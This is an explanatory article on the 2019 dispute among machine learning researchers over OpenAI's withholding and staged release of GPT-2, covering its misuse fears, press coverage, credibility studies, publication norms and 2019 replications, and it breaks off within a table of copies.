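# The backlash among machine learning researchers against OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019

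## What OpenAI announced and what it kept back

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, a San Francisco research company that was then a non-profit, announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. Many machine learning researchers objected, mostly on Twitter and in blog posts. They said that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to win publicity and had broken with the field's usual practice of publishing the programs described in its papers. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019. The argument continued after the release because far more capable systems have again raised the question of when, if ever, a developer should withhold an AI model.

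### The model and its samples

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, a high one to "mat" and a very low one to "although". To write text with the model, software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. A few hundred rounds produce a page of prose.

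The technical paper on the model, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, puts this as a product of probabilities. For a text made up of the symbols $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ (words or pieces of words),

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where each factor is the probability of one symbol given all the symbols before it. Training consists of showing the program real text and adjusting its internal numbers, bit by bit, so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Researchers call these numbers parameters, or weights. They are what a developer has to show for the cost of training. Whoever has the weights can run the model, and can also alter it by training it further on text of their own choosing, a step known as fine-tuning.

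Little about the method was new. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced GPT-2, called the model a "direct scale-up" of the company's earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its training text was about 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages. OpenAI collected the pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval, which meant that someone had found each page worth reading.

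The sample that most people remember begins with two human-written sentences about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation reads like a news story. It names the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and introduces an expert, Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who climbs a peak with his companions, sees the herd and comments on its dialect. The story contains errors, such as giving the unicorns four horns, but it keeps its characters and subject over nine paragraphs, which earlier programs could not reliably do. Radford and colleagues noted beneath the sample that it was the best of ten attempts.

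OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, changed topic without reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. The company admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" in the samples on its page, but thought they were not too unrepresentative.

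The full model's test results were mixed. It set records on seven of eight standard tests of word prediction without being trained for any of them. But it answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up, and its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues wrote that, without further tuning, the model was "still far from use-able" for practical work on such tasks. It was unusually good at producing fluent text, whether true or false, and that was the ability that worried OpenAI.

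### The terms of the February release

OpenAI published the technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the full model, the dataset and the training code. The paper describes four sizes of model, and OpenAI also withheld the two middle sizes.

The small model, which OpenAI released, had 117 million parameters by the company's first count. OpenAI later explained on its code page that its original counts were wrong and changed the figure to 124 million, so both numbers appear in writing about the episode. The small model was considerably less capable than the full model, which had earned the headlines and which OpenAI withheld. One test in the paper requires a model to predict the last word of a passage that a person can complete only after reading at least fifty words or so of context. The small model got 46% right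 and the full model 63%, against a previous record of 59%.

Accounts differ slightly on whether OpenAI released any of the training code. OpenAI's post lists it among the things withheld, but Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, writes that the February repository held some of the code necessary for training. Both are probably right, since a program that generates text has to define the network, and anyone training a model needs that definition too. According to Shevlane, the licence was a standard open-source one with an added request that people use GPT-2 "responsibly" and label its output, which he doubted a court could enforce.

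As to why it was holding back, OpenAI named four misuses that it could imagine:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

In the post, OpenAI did not report any such misuse of GPT-2, and it listed benefits alongside these fears, including writing assistants and better speech recognition. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the matter publicly again in six months. It also conceded that other groups had the skill to replicate GPT-2, that is, to train an equivalent model from the published description. Withholding the weights would only reduce the number of groups able to do so at first, which would give time to discuss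 publication norms, a field's shared expectations about what its members publish, when, and to whom.

In February 2019, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it would ever release the full model. An early copy of OpenAI's notes records that the code page said OpenAI had released only the smaller version "for now", but the post gave no schedule. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, for publishing larger versions one after another with time between them to watch for harm. In February it also did not offer API access, which would have let outsiders use the full model through OpenAI's servers without receiving the weights. It adopted that policy with its next model, GPT-3. The alternative most researchers had in mind was letting anyone download the weights, now called open weights.

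### Why researchers expected the model

In much of machine learning, researchers study software, which a paper describes only imperfectly. According to Shevlane, the best description of a model is the model itself, including both its code and its weights. Sharing the code lets others repeat the experiment, and sharing the weights lets them check that the model performs as claimed. Once a paper is published, its authors can ask for a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the idea. By 2019 researchers expected software to be shared just as freely, and they usually put it on GitHub, a code-sharing website, at about the time the paper came out.

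In the most recent large example, three months earlier, *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced that Google was releasing the code and trained weights of BERT, a language model that had set records on eleven tasks. The larger version of BERT had about 345 million parameters, close to the size of the second-smallest GPT-2. Devlin and Chang wrote that anyone could use the release to build a leading question-answering system in about half an hour on one of Google's specialised chips, or in a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. BERT was poorly suited to writing long passages, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not exact, but it was the natural one for researchers to draw. OpenAI had followed the custom too. In June 2018 it opened a repository with the code and weights of the first GPT (listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software).

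OpenAI's name and early statements had also suggested openness. In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as code, papers or blog posts, and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reprinted the passage the same day, in an article contrasting the new non-profit with laboratories guided by commercial interests. Someone who remembered only this could fairly feel that OpenAI had broken its word in 2019.

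But the company had already been qualifying the promise for some time. OpenAI said on an early version of its "About" page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, that it would not keep information private "for private benefit" but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private where safety was a concern. It went further in its 2018 Charter, a public statement of its principles, writing that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was arguing this in public at the time. OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence in the GPT-2 announcement and presented its decision as perhaps the first case of this reduced publishing.

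OpenAI had warned that it might publish less of its research, but hardly anyone expected it to do so within a year, or over a program that generated text. One of the first complaints on Twitter came from a user named James, who told the company's policy director, Jack Clark, that he had read the Charter. He wrote that if OpenAI was "already" closing off its research, it might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper".

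### How OpenAI reached the decision

Shevlane gives the fullest account of the decision, based on interviews with OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. The idea of withholding research was circulating before GPT-2 was finished. In 2018 Miles Brundage and many co-authors, several of them at OpenAI, asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons. They left the question open. One of them, by then at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap" and that doing something about them was harder.

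A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff spent much of 2018 playing with versions of GPT-2 and asking one another, and people they knew, whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". (Deep fakes are realistic forged images or videos made with AI.) Many, including Cameron, were confused, and a good number were alarmed. Some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. The model kept improving as training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate false news stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted them to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and the alarm grew.

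Fear of misuse was one motive for withholding GPT-2. Cameron, a member of OpenAI's policy team, described another as "symbolic" and asked, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" A second member of the team also spoke of symbolism. Cameron expected progress to speed up and thought that a field which had never practised holding anything back would be unready when it mattered. Cameron therefore thought it better to start early, even if the first attempt looked like "a big joke".

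The final prompt for OpenAI's announcement was a Google blog post published on 29 January 2019. In it, two Google researchers described Transformer-XL, a related design for language models, and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting possible uses. Cameron and his colleagues took this to mean that Google would soon have similar abilities and would release them in the usual way, without discussing the risks. Cameron remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days after the post.

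Cameron was speaking in 2020 about a decision he had helped to make, and people tidy up their reasons in retrospect. But his account is hardly flattering to the company. OpenAI's wishes to set an example and to speak before Google did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so to that extent the critics were right to suspect that the company had more than safety in mind. Still, the alarm inside the company seems to have been real.

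### The embargo and the first reactions

OpenAI briefed selected journalists by email before the announcement, on condition that they publish nothing until a set time. Such embargoes are common in science and technology news. The technology site The Next Web, in an article critical of both the company and the press, explained that the embargo led to a batch of articles appearing together on 14 February, before researchers had had a chance to read the paper.

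Several headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous" to release, which OpenAI's blog post never did. The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the phrase to OpenAI. So did Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, whose full headline ends "That's Too Dangerous to Release". KSL's *This AI is so good at writing* told readers that the creators would not let them use it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later said they had not meant journalists to think they knew GPT-2 was dangerous. They said they were just not sure it was safe, and that their concern was with text generators in general. The Next Web thought OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion because its email had mixed news of one system with an argument about the ethics of releasing any.

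Researchers also had a grievance about access. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote on Twitter that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model, "but journalists did", and that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". OpenAI did consult some outsiders. The acknowledgements thank Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, among others, for comments on drafts of the post and the paper, but nothing in them suggests that he could test the model. It is also unclear how much access each journalist had. Gardner himself first wrote that the media had early access to "the results", and *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019), a Bloomberg story, printed a sample provided by OpenAI about a stolen train carriage of nuclear material. Gardner's main objection still stands, because the people best able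 to judge the model had only a paper and a weaker version to work from while the press was already shaping public opinion of it.

The first eleven days went as follows.

- **14 February:** OpenAI publishes the post, the paper and the small model. The embargo ends, and complaints to Jack Clark begin on Twitter.
- **15 February:** The Independent's article appears. Clark replies to critics on Twitter that part of the purpose is to have this conversation.
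- **16 February:** Fortune carries Kahn's story.
- **17 February:** TechCrunch publishes an article whose headline, which Bailey, in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*, passed on to readers of a blog about digital scholarship, again has the words "too dangerous to release".
- **19 February:** Gardner posts his complaint about the press. The same day Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, mocks the announcement on Twitter.
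- **25 February:** The podcast This Week in Machine Learning and AI publishes a live-streamed panel as TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage speak for OpenAI. With them are Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the machine learning researchers Stephen Merity and Robert Munro. Sam Charrington, the programme's host, moderates.

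## Did OpenAI exaggerate the danger?

Well before she joined the panel, Anima Anandkumar called OpenAI's decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet, according to Vincent (2019) in The Verge. She also argued with Jack Clark on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using the claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release" as clickbait. Clark answered that OpenAI feared people would use the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes this exchange in his post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", which Zeus News carries.

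The words "too dangerous" came from the headlines, so Anandkumar's charge, as she worded it, was not quite fair. Her comments to Vincent were milder and harder to answer. She admired the people at OpenAI and found the work interesting, but said "it doesn't warrant this type of media attention", which she thought unhealthy for researchers and the public. The Next Web paraphrased her concern as fake news about AI, rather than fake news written by AI. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, was among those who called the affair an irresponsible publicity stunt.

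OpenAI denied that it had wanted this kind of coverage. Miles Brundage told Vincent that the company had warned journalists that the model sometimes broke down, and had hoped they would notice this when they tried it. Some did, he said, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". He also conceded that the announcement should have distinguished more precisely between what GPT-2 could do and what later systems might do. Lipton was unpersuaded. The big stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's blog post, and he thought the company had probably arranged this, as the embargo confirms. He added that OpenAI had a history of seeking publicity this way. The New York Times had once covered its finding that a program trained towards the wrong objective will learn to do something its makers don't want, which surprised nobody in the field. Even so, Lipton found it plausible that the fake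 articles had honestly worried the staff. That seems right, since OpenAI could have been sincerely worried even though it courted attention.

### Whether the text was any use to a deceiver

In a tweet he marked as trolling, Yann LeCun wrote on 19 February that every new human being could potentially generate fake news, spread conspiracy theories and influence people, and asked whether we should stop making babies. His argument was that almost anything can be misused, so a list of imaginable misuses is no reason to withhold something. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's February post, which named four misuses without estimating how likely any of them was. But LeCun left out cost. People hired to write propaganda have to be paid, and each can write only so many posts in a day, while a program that is already running can produce another thousand for very little.

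Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news with AI, told Vincent that the quality of the writing rarely limits fake news, since much of it is copied and pasted from pieces of other stories. "You don't need fancy machine learning for that," he said. Fluent prose wouldn't get a spammer past most filters either, because they also check signals such as the sender's IP address and recent activity. Rao accepted that people could misuse GPT-2, but said the same of every similar model already released. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that this one was dangerous. Anandkumar said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), "We're still very far away from the risks."

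The most concrete reply came from Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried mainly about astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support for a cause. His example was the flood of bogus comments supporting the US Federal Communications Commission's decision to abandon net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Those comments could be identified as fake because nearly all of them followed the same few templates. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but a model like GPT-2 could generate any number of short, different, realistic ones on either side of any question. Its tendency to lose coherence over several paragraphs would hardly matter in a two-sentence comment.

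This directly answers Rao's first point, because copying and pasting takes little effort but is also how fakers get caught. It is a weaker answer to his second. Zelikman himself noted that Google's reCAPTCHA, a widely used test for telling people from bots, was moving towards checks on identity and activity, which he expected to help at least for a while. He was also reasoning from published samples, and had not run such a campaign or tested whether moderators would spot one.

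OpenAI defended its decision as a precaution taken before anyone had proof of harm. Amanda Askell and Brundage said in the panel discussion that they were not highly confident that good uses of the model would outweigh bad ones. Brundage stressed to Vincent that releasing the weights was irreversible. Clark compared the model to the face-swapping programs behind deepfakes, which their makers had released openly and which people soon used to make pornography of women and men without their consent. On Twitter, he asked how to assess the risk of a system whose abilities emerge only through testing, and who should assess it. Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI, told two Facebook researchers in a conversation quoted by Axios that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy, and "now we're paying the price".

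The two sides disagreed about the burden of proof. Rao wanted OpenAI to demonstrate the danger before it broke with custom, while OpenAI thought that a demonstration might come only after the harm, when nobody could take the model back. Both positions are defensible, but OpenAI published no experiment in February on whether readers believed the model's output, though it had had the full model for months before the announcement and could have run at least a small one.

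### An ordinary method with a surprising result

Lipton argued mainly that the research was unremarkable. In 2018 the Allen Institute had released ELMo, a pair of large language models whose internal representations improved many other systems, and Google had followed with BERT. That December, Google's Magenta group had applied the same kind of network as GPT-2 to piano music, and Lipton, who has a background as a musician, was surprised by how well the pieces held together over time. After that, he found a text model that stayed on its subject "interesting but not surprising". He called GPT-2 the sort of "science-as-usual" step that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce within a month or two.

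Lipton had considered the risk from such technology real since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake reviews of a chosen product in the style of a chosen reviewer. But he was puzzled that OpenAI behaved as if its model were different from everyone else's. A reader named Kaj objected in a comment on the post that OpenAI had already answered this by saying it only wanted to buy time. Lipton replied that trying to address the problem was not the same as answering it convincingly, and that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious debate about misuse.

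Another reader, Bruce, directed a centre for communication and health at Northwestern University. He replied to Lipton that he had known about machine learning since the 1980s and had even published on it, but had no idea that programs could now write long, coherent passages. He suggested that Lipton had perhaps lost some perspective on how remarkable that was.

Jeremy Howard had co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, and had helped to develop some of the techniques behind models like GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed with the critics that the work contained no real algorithmic leap, but wrote that the academics' "nothing to see here" reaction "misses the point entirely". He said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He had been warning about misuse of language models for some time, with little effect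 until OpenAI showed people what one could do. He thought OpenAI had demonstrated something qualitatively different from anything before it, and that a foreign power wanting to expand its disinformation campaigns was most likely to abuse it.

Lipton and Howard hardly differ on the facts. Lipton mostly asked whether the method was new, and it was not, as OpenAI itself had said. Howard asked whether the output could help a deceiver in ways that earlier programs could not. A familiar design could still help deceivers if, with more data and computing power, it began to write text that passes for a person's. Equally, a technical breakthrough would be no threat if propagandists had never been short of text, which is why Rao's objection is more relevant than Lipton's.

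The two questions got tangled partly because calling a program dangerous implies that it works unusually well. Researchers normally convince sceptical colleagues of an advance by letting them test it. OpenAI seemed to be claiming an important advance through the newspapers, for a model that its peers could not try. "This is nothing new" is a natural reply to that claim, although it has little bearing on risk. Vincent reported that researchers were joking that week that they too had made an amazing breakthrough but it was too dangerous to share, a joke that treats the warning as a boast. Years later, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, Thickstun used GPT-2 as an example in arguing that investors hear that AI is powerful when OpenAI proclaims that it is dangerous. A company therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger, but whether OpenAI did so has to be checked against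 what the model could do.

The evidence on GPT-2's samples mostly favors OpenAI. The machine learning researcher Ryan Lowe, in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), asked how many prompts the company had tried before choosing the ones it displayed. But he credited it with publishing hundreds of unselected samples and stating how many attempts each featured sample had taken, which he had rarely seen in other papers, "including my own". He also pointed to a chart showing that GPT-2's text overlapped less with its training data than real web text did, which makes it unlikely that the model was mostly copying.

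The test scores are easier to bend. Zelikman answered the "nothing new" camp with GPT-2's result on LAMBADA, the last-word test in OpenAI's paper. He used a measure called perplexity, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the right word. For $N$ passages, with $p_i$ the probability given to the correct last word of passage $i$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

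A model that was always certain of the right word would score 1, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would score 10. Zelikman estimated that people would score roughly 1 to 2. GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous best program scored 99, so GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12%, compared with about 1% for the earlier program.

The improvement in perplexity looks enormous, but on the same test the share of passages with the right answer rose only from 59% to 63%. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives the right word a near-zero probability, whereas accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. People could therefore cite perplexity to argue that the advance was large, or accuracy to argue that it was small. Neither measures whether readers would believe a fake news story.

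### How credible readers found the stories

After the February announcement, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch worked with OpenAI to put that question to readers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, describes two rounds of this work.

In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraph or two. The researchers picked the few most readable continuations from each batch of about 20. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the genuine article. The 75% figure is the most alarming in the report, but it applies only to continuations a person had selected as the best.

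The second round, in October 2019, removed that help. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, but nobody selected the better stories. For each model, 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story. They rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4 each, and Kreps and McCain converted the total into a score between 1 and 10.

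| Model (parameters) | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion (full model) | 6.91 |

The full model scored about 3 out of 4 on each question. Its lead over the 774-million-parameter model was not statistically significant, though its best stories did somewhat better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving perfect marks, compared with 14 for the smaller model. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought a machine had produced it. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, while others explained the errors away. Believability affected readers' verdicts more than accuracy did, and it varied less between models.

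These results go against Anandkumar's remark that the risks were still very far away. In 2019 GPT-2 could already write, without supervision, foreign news that many Americans found fairly credible, and the participants were better educated than the general population. But the study covered a single news event, and the second round had no genuine article for comparison. It also left out the small model, so it cannot show how much more believable the withheld models were than the one OpenAI had already released. The study doesn't answer Rao's objection either, because a hired writer can also produce a credible story about a cargo ship, and the study did not measure whether having more such stories would help anyone running a campaign.

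Some of the other research in OpenAI's report strengthens the case for concern, though not always the case for withholding the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of each. The report also summarises work by Adelani and colleagues, who took the small model, which anyone could download from the first day, and fine-tuned it to write fake Amazon and Yelp reviews that convinced people.

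OpenAI's view of filters ended up close to Rao's. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that fighting online abuse would continue to depend on a message's wording and on other signals, such as how quickly someone wrote it or how many accounts shared an IP address. They observed that the big platforms always emphasised these other signals when describing their defences.

### The record of misuse

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the model by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and by consulting security experts. By November 2019 it had found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in public forums. It had found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman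 and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February release. If so, OpenAI's warning had given some would-be abusers the idea.

It is debatable how much this clean record proves. For most of those nine months outsiders could not download the full model, so its absence from the forums is no evidence that it was harmless. The 774-million-parameter model, whose output readers found about as credible, had been public only since August. OpenAI also admitted that it could not see what the most capable groups, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Still, the company had predicted trouble and reported finding hardly any. It concluded that the threat from less skilled abusers was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

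In mid-2024 Clark, who had by then left OpenAI for the rival AI company Anthropic, wrote in his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, that all four misuses OpenAI had listed had happened. But they had mostly happened with much better systems that came out far later, and so far they had mattered less than OpenAI expected. He wrote that the most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

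Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining an abuser like itself. It had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few organisations had comparable skills and resources. Large-scale abuse came only with products such as ChatGPT, which anyone could use by typing into a box. He also came round to a view much like Rao's complaint five years earlier, writing that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each misuse it named and that this had made its reasoning harder to trust. He made an exception for the work on synthetic news articles.

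Clark's admission of error deserves more weight than the same remark from an opponent because he helped make OpenAI's case in 2019. He was also using GPT-2 as a cautionary example in a 2024 argument, having grown wary of strict AI regulation based on forecasts. His impression that the harms had been modest covers only the first five years, and he gave no figures for fraud or propaganda to support it. But his account of the timing fits what OpenAI's own monitoring found in 2019. The company correctly predicted the kinds of abuse that language models would make easier, but it mistakenly thought GPT-2 had brought them close.

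## Did withholding the model harm science, and could it work?

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, thanked OpenAI for raising the question of misuse but disagreed with its decision to withhold GPT-2. In his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he argued that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and would hold back a field that had advanced quickly because people could build on one another's programs. Other critics added that withholding the model would fail anyway, since someone would soon train a copy.

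### What outsiders lost

Zhang was concerned about verification. Nobody would doubt this result, he wrote, because OpenAI had a good reputation, but it had earned that reputation by sharing its earlier work. If announcing results without releasing the work behind them became normal, dishonest groups could do it too, and nobody could catch them. Anyone could compare the small model's scores with those in the paper, but the claims that had alarmed people were about the full model.

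The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital civil liberties group, thought the secrecy also hindered safety. The EFF wrote that OpenAI had listed risks without rigorously assessing them, and that independent researchers could neither study those risks nor look for ways to reduce them. It asked OpenAI to release the full model to at least academics.

The EFF also feared that withholding GPT-2 would weaken the norm of publishing research. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and they publish partly because their peers expect it. If a respected non-profit stopped, they would have an excuse to stop too. Universities would suffer most, because few of them can afford to train a large model. Salesforce researchers later estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while fine-tuning BERT on a standard set of questions cost about $3. A university group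 can easily afford to fine-tune a model, but only if someone else has trained it and shared the weights.

Sam Bowman, who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's post, told Axios that the decision felt like "a worst-of-both-worlds compromise". He said it slowed researchers down without any real long-term effect on safety.

Many researchers thought that judging GPT-2's risks was their job, since a field learns what a model can do by having many people try it. A Berkeley doctoral student defended this view to Shevlane but acknowledged that open testing may show that people can misuse a model, "and at that point, it's too late". A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help to detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government in East Africa. Neither point undermines the EFF's request, however, provided that the academics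 kept the weights to themselves and included some social scientists.

### The case for a delay

Zhang thought that other groups would reproduce any discovery within years, if not months, unless some outside force stopped research. GPT-2 looked easier to reproduce than most discoveries because it was an enlarged version of a known design. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two.

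The charge that anyone could rebuild GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with the complaint that withholding it harmed science, because scientists could then rebuild it too and would lose little. The two are compatible only because a government could pay the cost of rebuilding the model and many university groups could not. Withholding the weights would then hamper those groups without stopping the most capable abusers, though it would stop less capable ones, such as a spammer who could run a finished model but not train one. OpenAI had said from the start that it expected others to copy the model and only wanted to limit who could do so first. It told Axios that it had sounded the alarm because the model was easy to copy.

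The rest of OpenAI's defence did not depend on the delay. OpenAI pointed out that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated what to publish, and hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study for AI, giving researchers some practice at withholding work before they built something really dangerous. Kristian Hammond, a Northwestern University professor who also ran an AI company, called the decision "amazingly responsible". By this reasoning, the exercise could be useful even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. But people also learn to ignore false alarms, and a norm needs support from more than one laboratory. The EFF doubted that any single organisation could judge its own work objectively, and wanted OpenAI to consult a much wider group of experts before making such a decision.

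Ryan Lowe, who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, took a middle position in his KDnuggets article. He was unsure whether GPT-2 deserved this much caution, and asked how long the decision would delay abusers and how much it would harm reproducibility. But he was certain that the field needed standards for releasing research, and "a venue that is not Twitter" to discuss them. He proposed a workshop at one of the big conferences and a safety checklist for authors. He was disappointed by the sarcasm of prominent researchers, which he thought taught newcomers to dismiss the whole subject.

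In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, invited researchers and managers to a dinner. The guests discussed whether company laboratories should check their papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but could not agree.

### The comparison with computer security

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw privately, then publishing the details once the maker has patched it. The EFF considered the analogy useless because no maker could patch the public's readiness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. It also argued that waiting would not reduce the risk, since powerful institutions would use the time to build their own models.

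Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Security researchers commonly argue that attackers will find a flaw anyway, that defenders need to know about it, and that secrecy is poor protection. Critics of OpenAI said the same about language models. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

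According to Shevlane and Dafoe, these arguments suit software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Misuse of AI tends to exploit people's habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody would want them to give up.

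The same difficulty weakens part of Zhang's case. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, which society has to restrict, and deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He argued that Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that anyone could alter a picture, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody knows. But readers have always known that people can lie in writing. Knowing about GPT-2 does not help them tell which of a thousand comments came from real people, and general suspicion may lead them to stop believing true reports.

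Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it. Published weights particularly help those who cannot pay for training. With GPT-2, that included both spammers and graduate students, so OpenAI could not easily stop one group without stopping the other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, so their result cannot settle whether to publish.

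### Staged release and the four partners

In May 2019 OpenAI changed its policy and began a staged release. It published the second-smallest model (345 million parameters by its first count, 355 million by its later one) because it judged that many groups could already train a similar one. It also offered the two larger models to selected partners and published about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting to help researchers working on detection. The 774-million-parameter model followed on 20 August. These steps partly met Zhang's fallback proposal of a short delay before release, but he had wanted OpenAI to commit to a date for the full model, and it still had not done so.

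Besides Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, Solaiman and colleagues name two partners. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect that output after the model was fine-tuned. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive a model, used a secure interface to sample from it, or did both. Each arrangement took extensive negotiation.

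OpenAI itself chose only four groups as partners, and almost everyone else had the same access as the general public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that outside testers need not fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

A group at the University of Washington that wanted to study fake news applied for access to GPT-2. According to Rowan Zellers, its lead researcher, OpenAI offered a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, without the weights or any control over how the software picked words. The group decided it could not do its research that way, so it built its own model.

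### The copies of 2019

Four models of about GPT-2's full size put the charge of futility to the test.

| Model | Announced in 2019 | Parameters | Cost of computing | Weights of the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | late May | 1.5 billion | about $25,000 | to researchers on request, public in September |
| Connor Leahy's copy | June | 1.5 billion | about $43,000, donated | withheld until after OpenAI's release |
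| OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | 22 August | 1.5 billion | about $500,000 for ten attempts, donated | public at once |
| CTRL (Salesforce) | September | 1.63 billion | two weeks on 256 processor cores | public at once |

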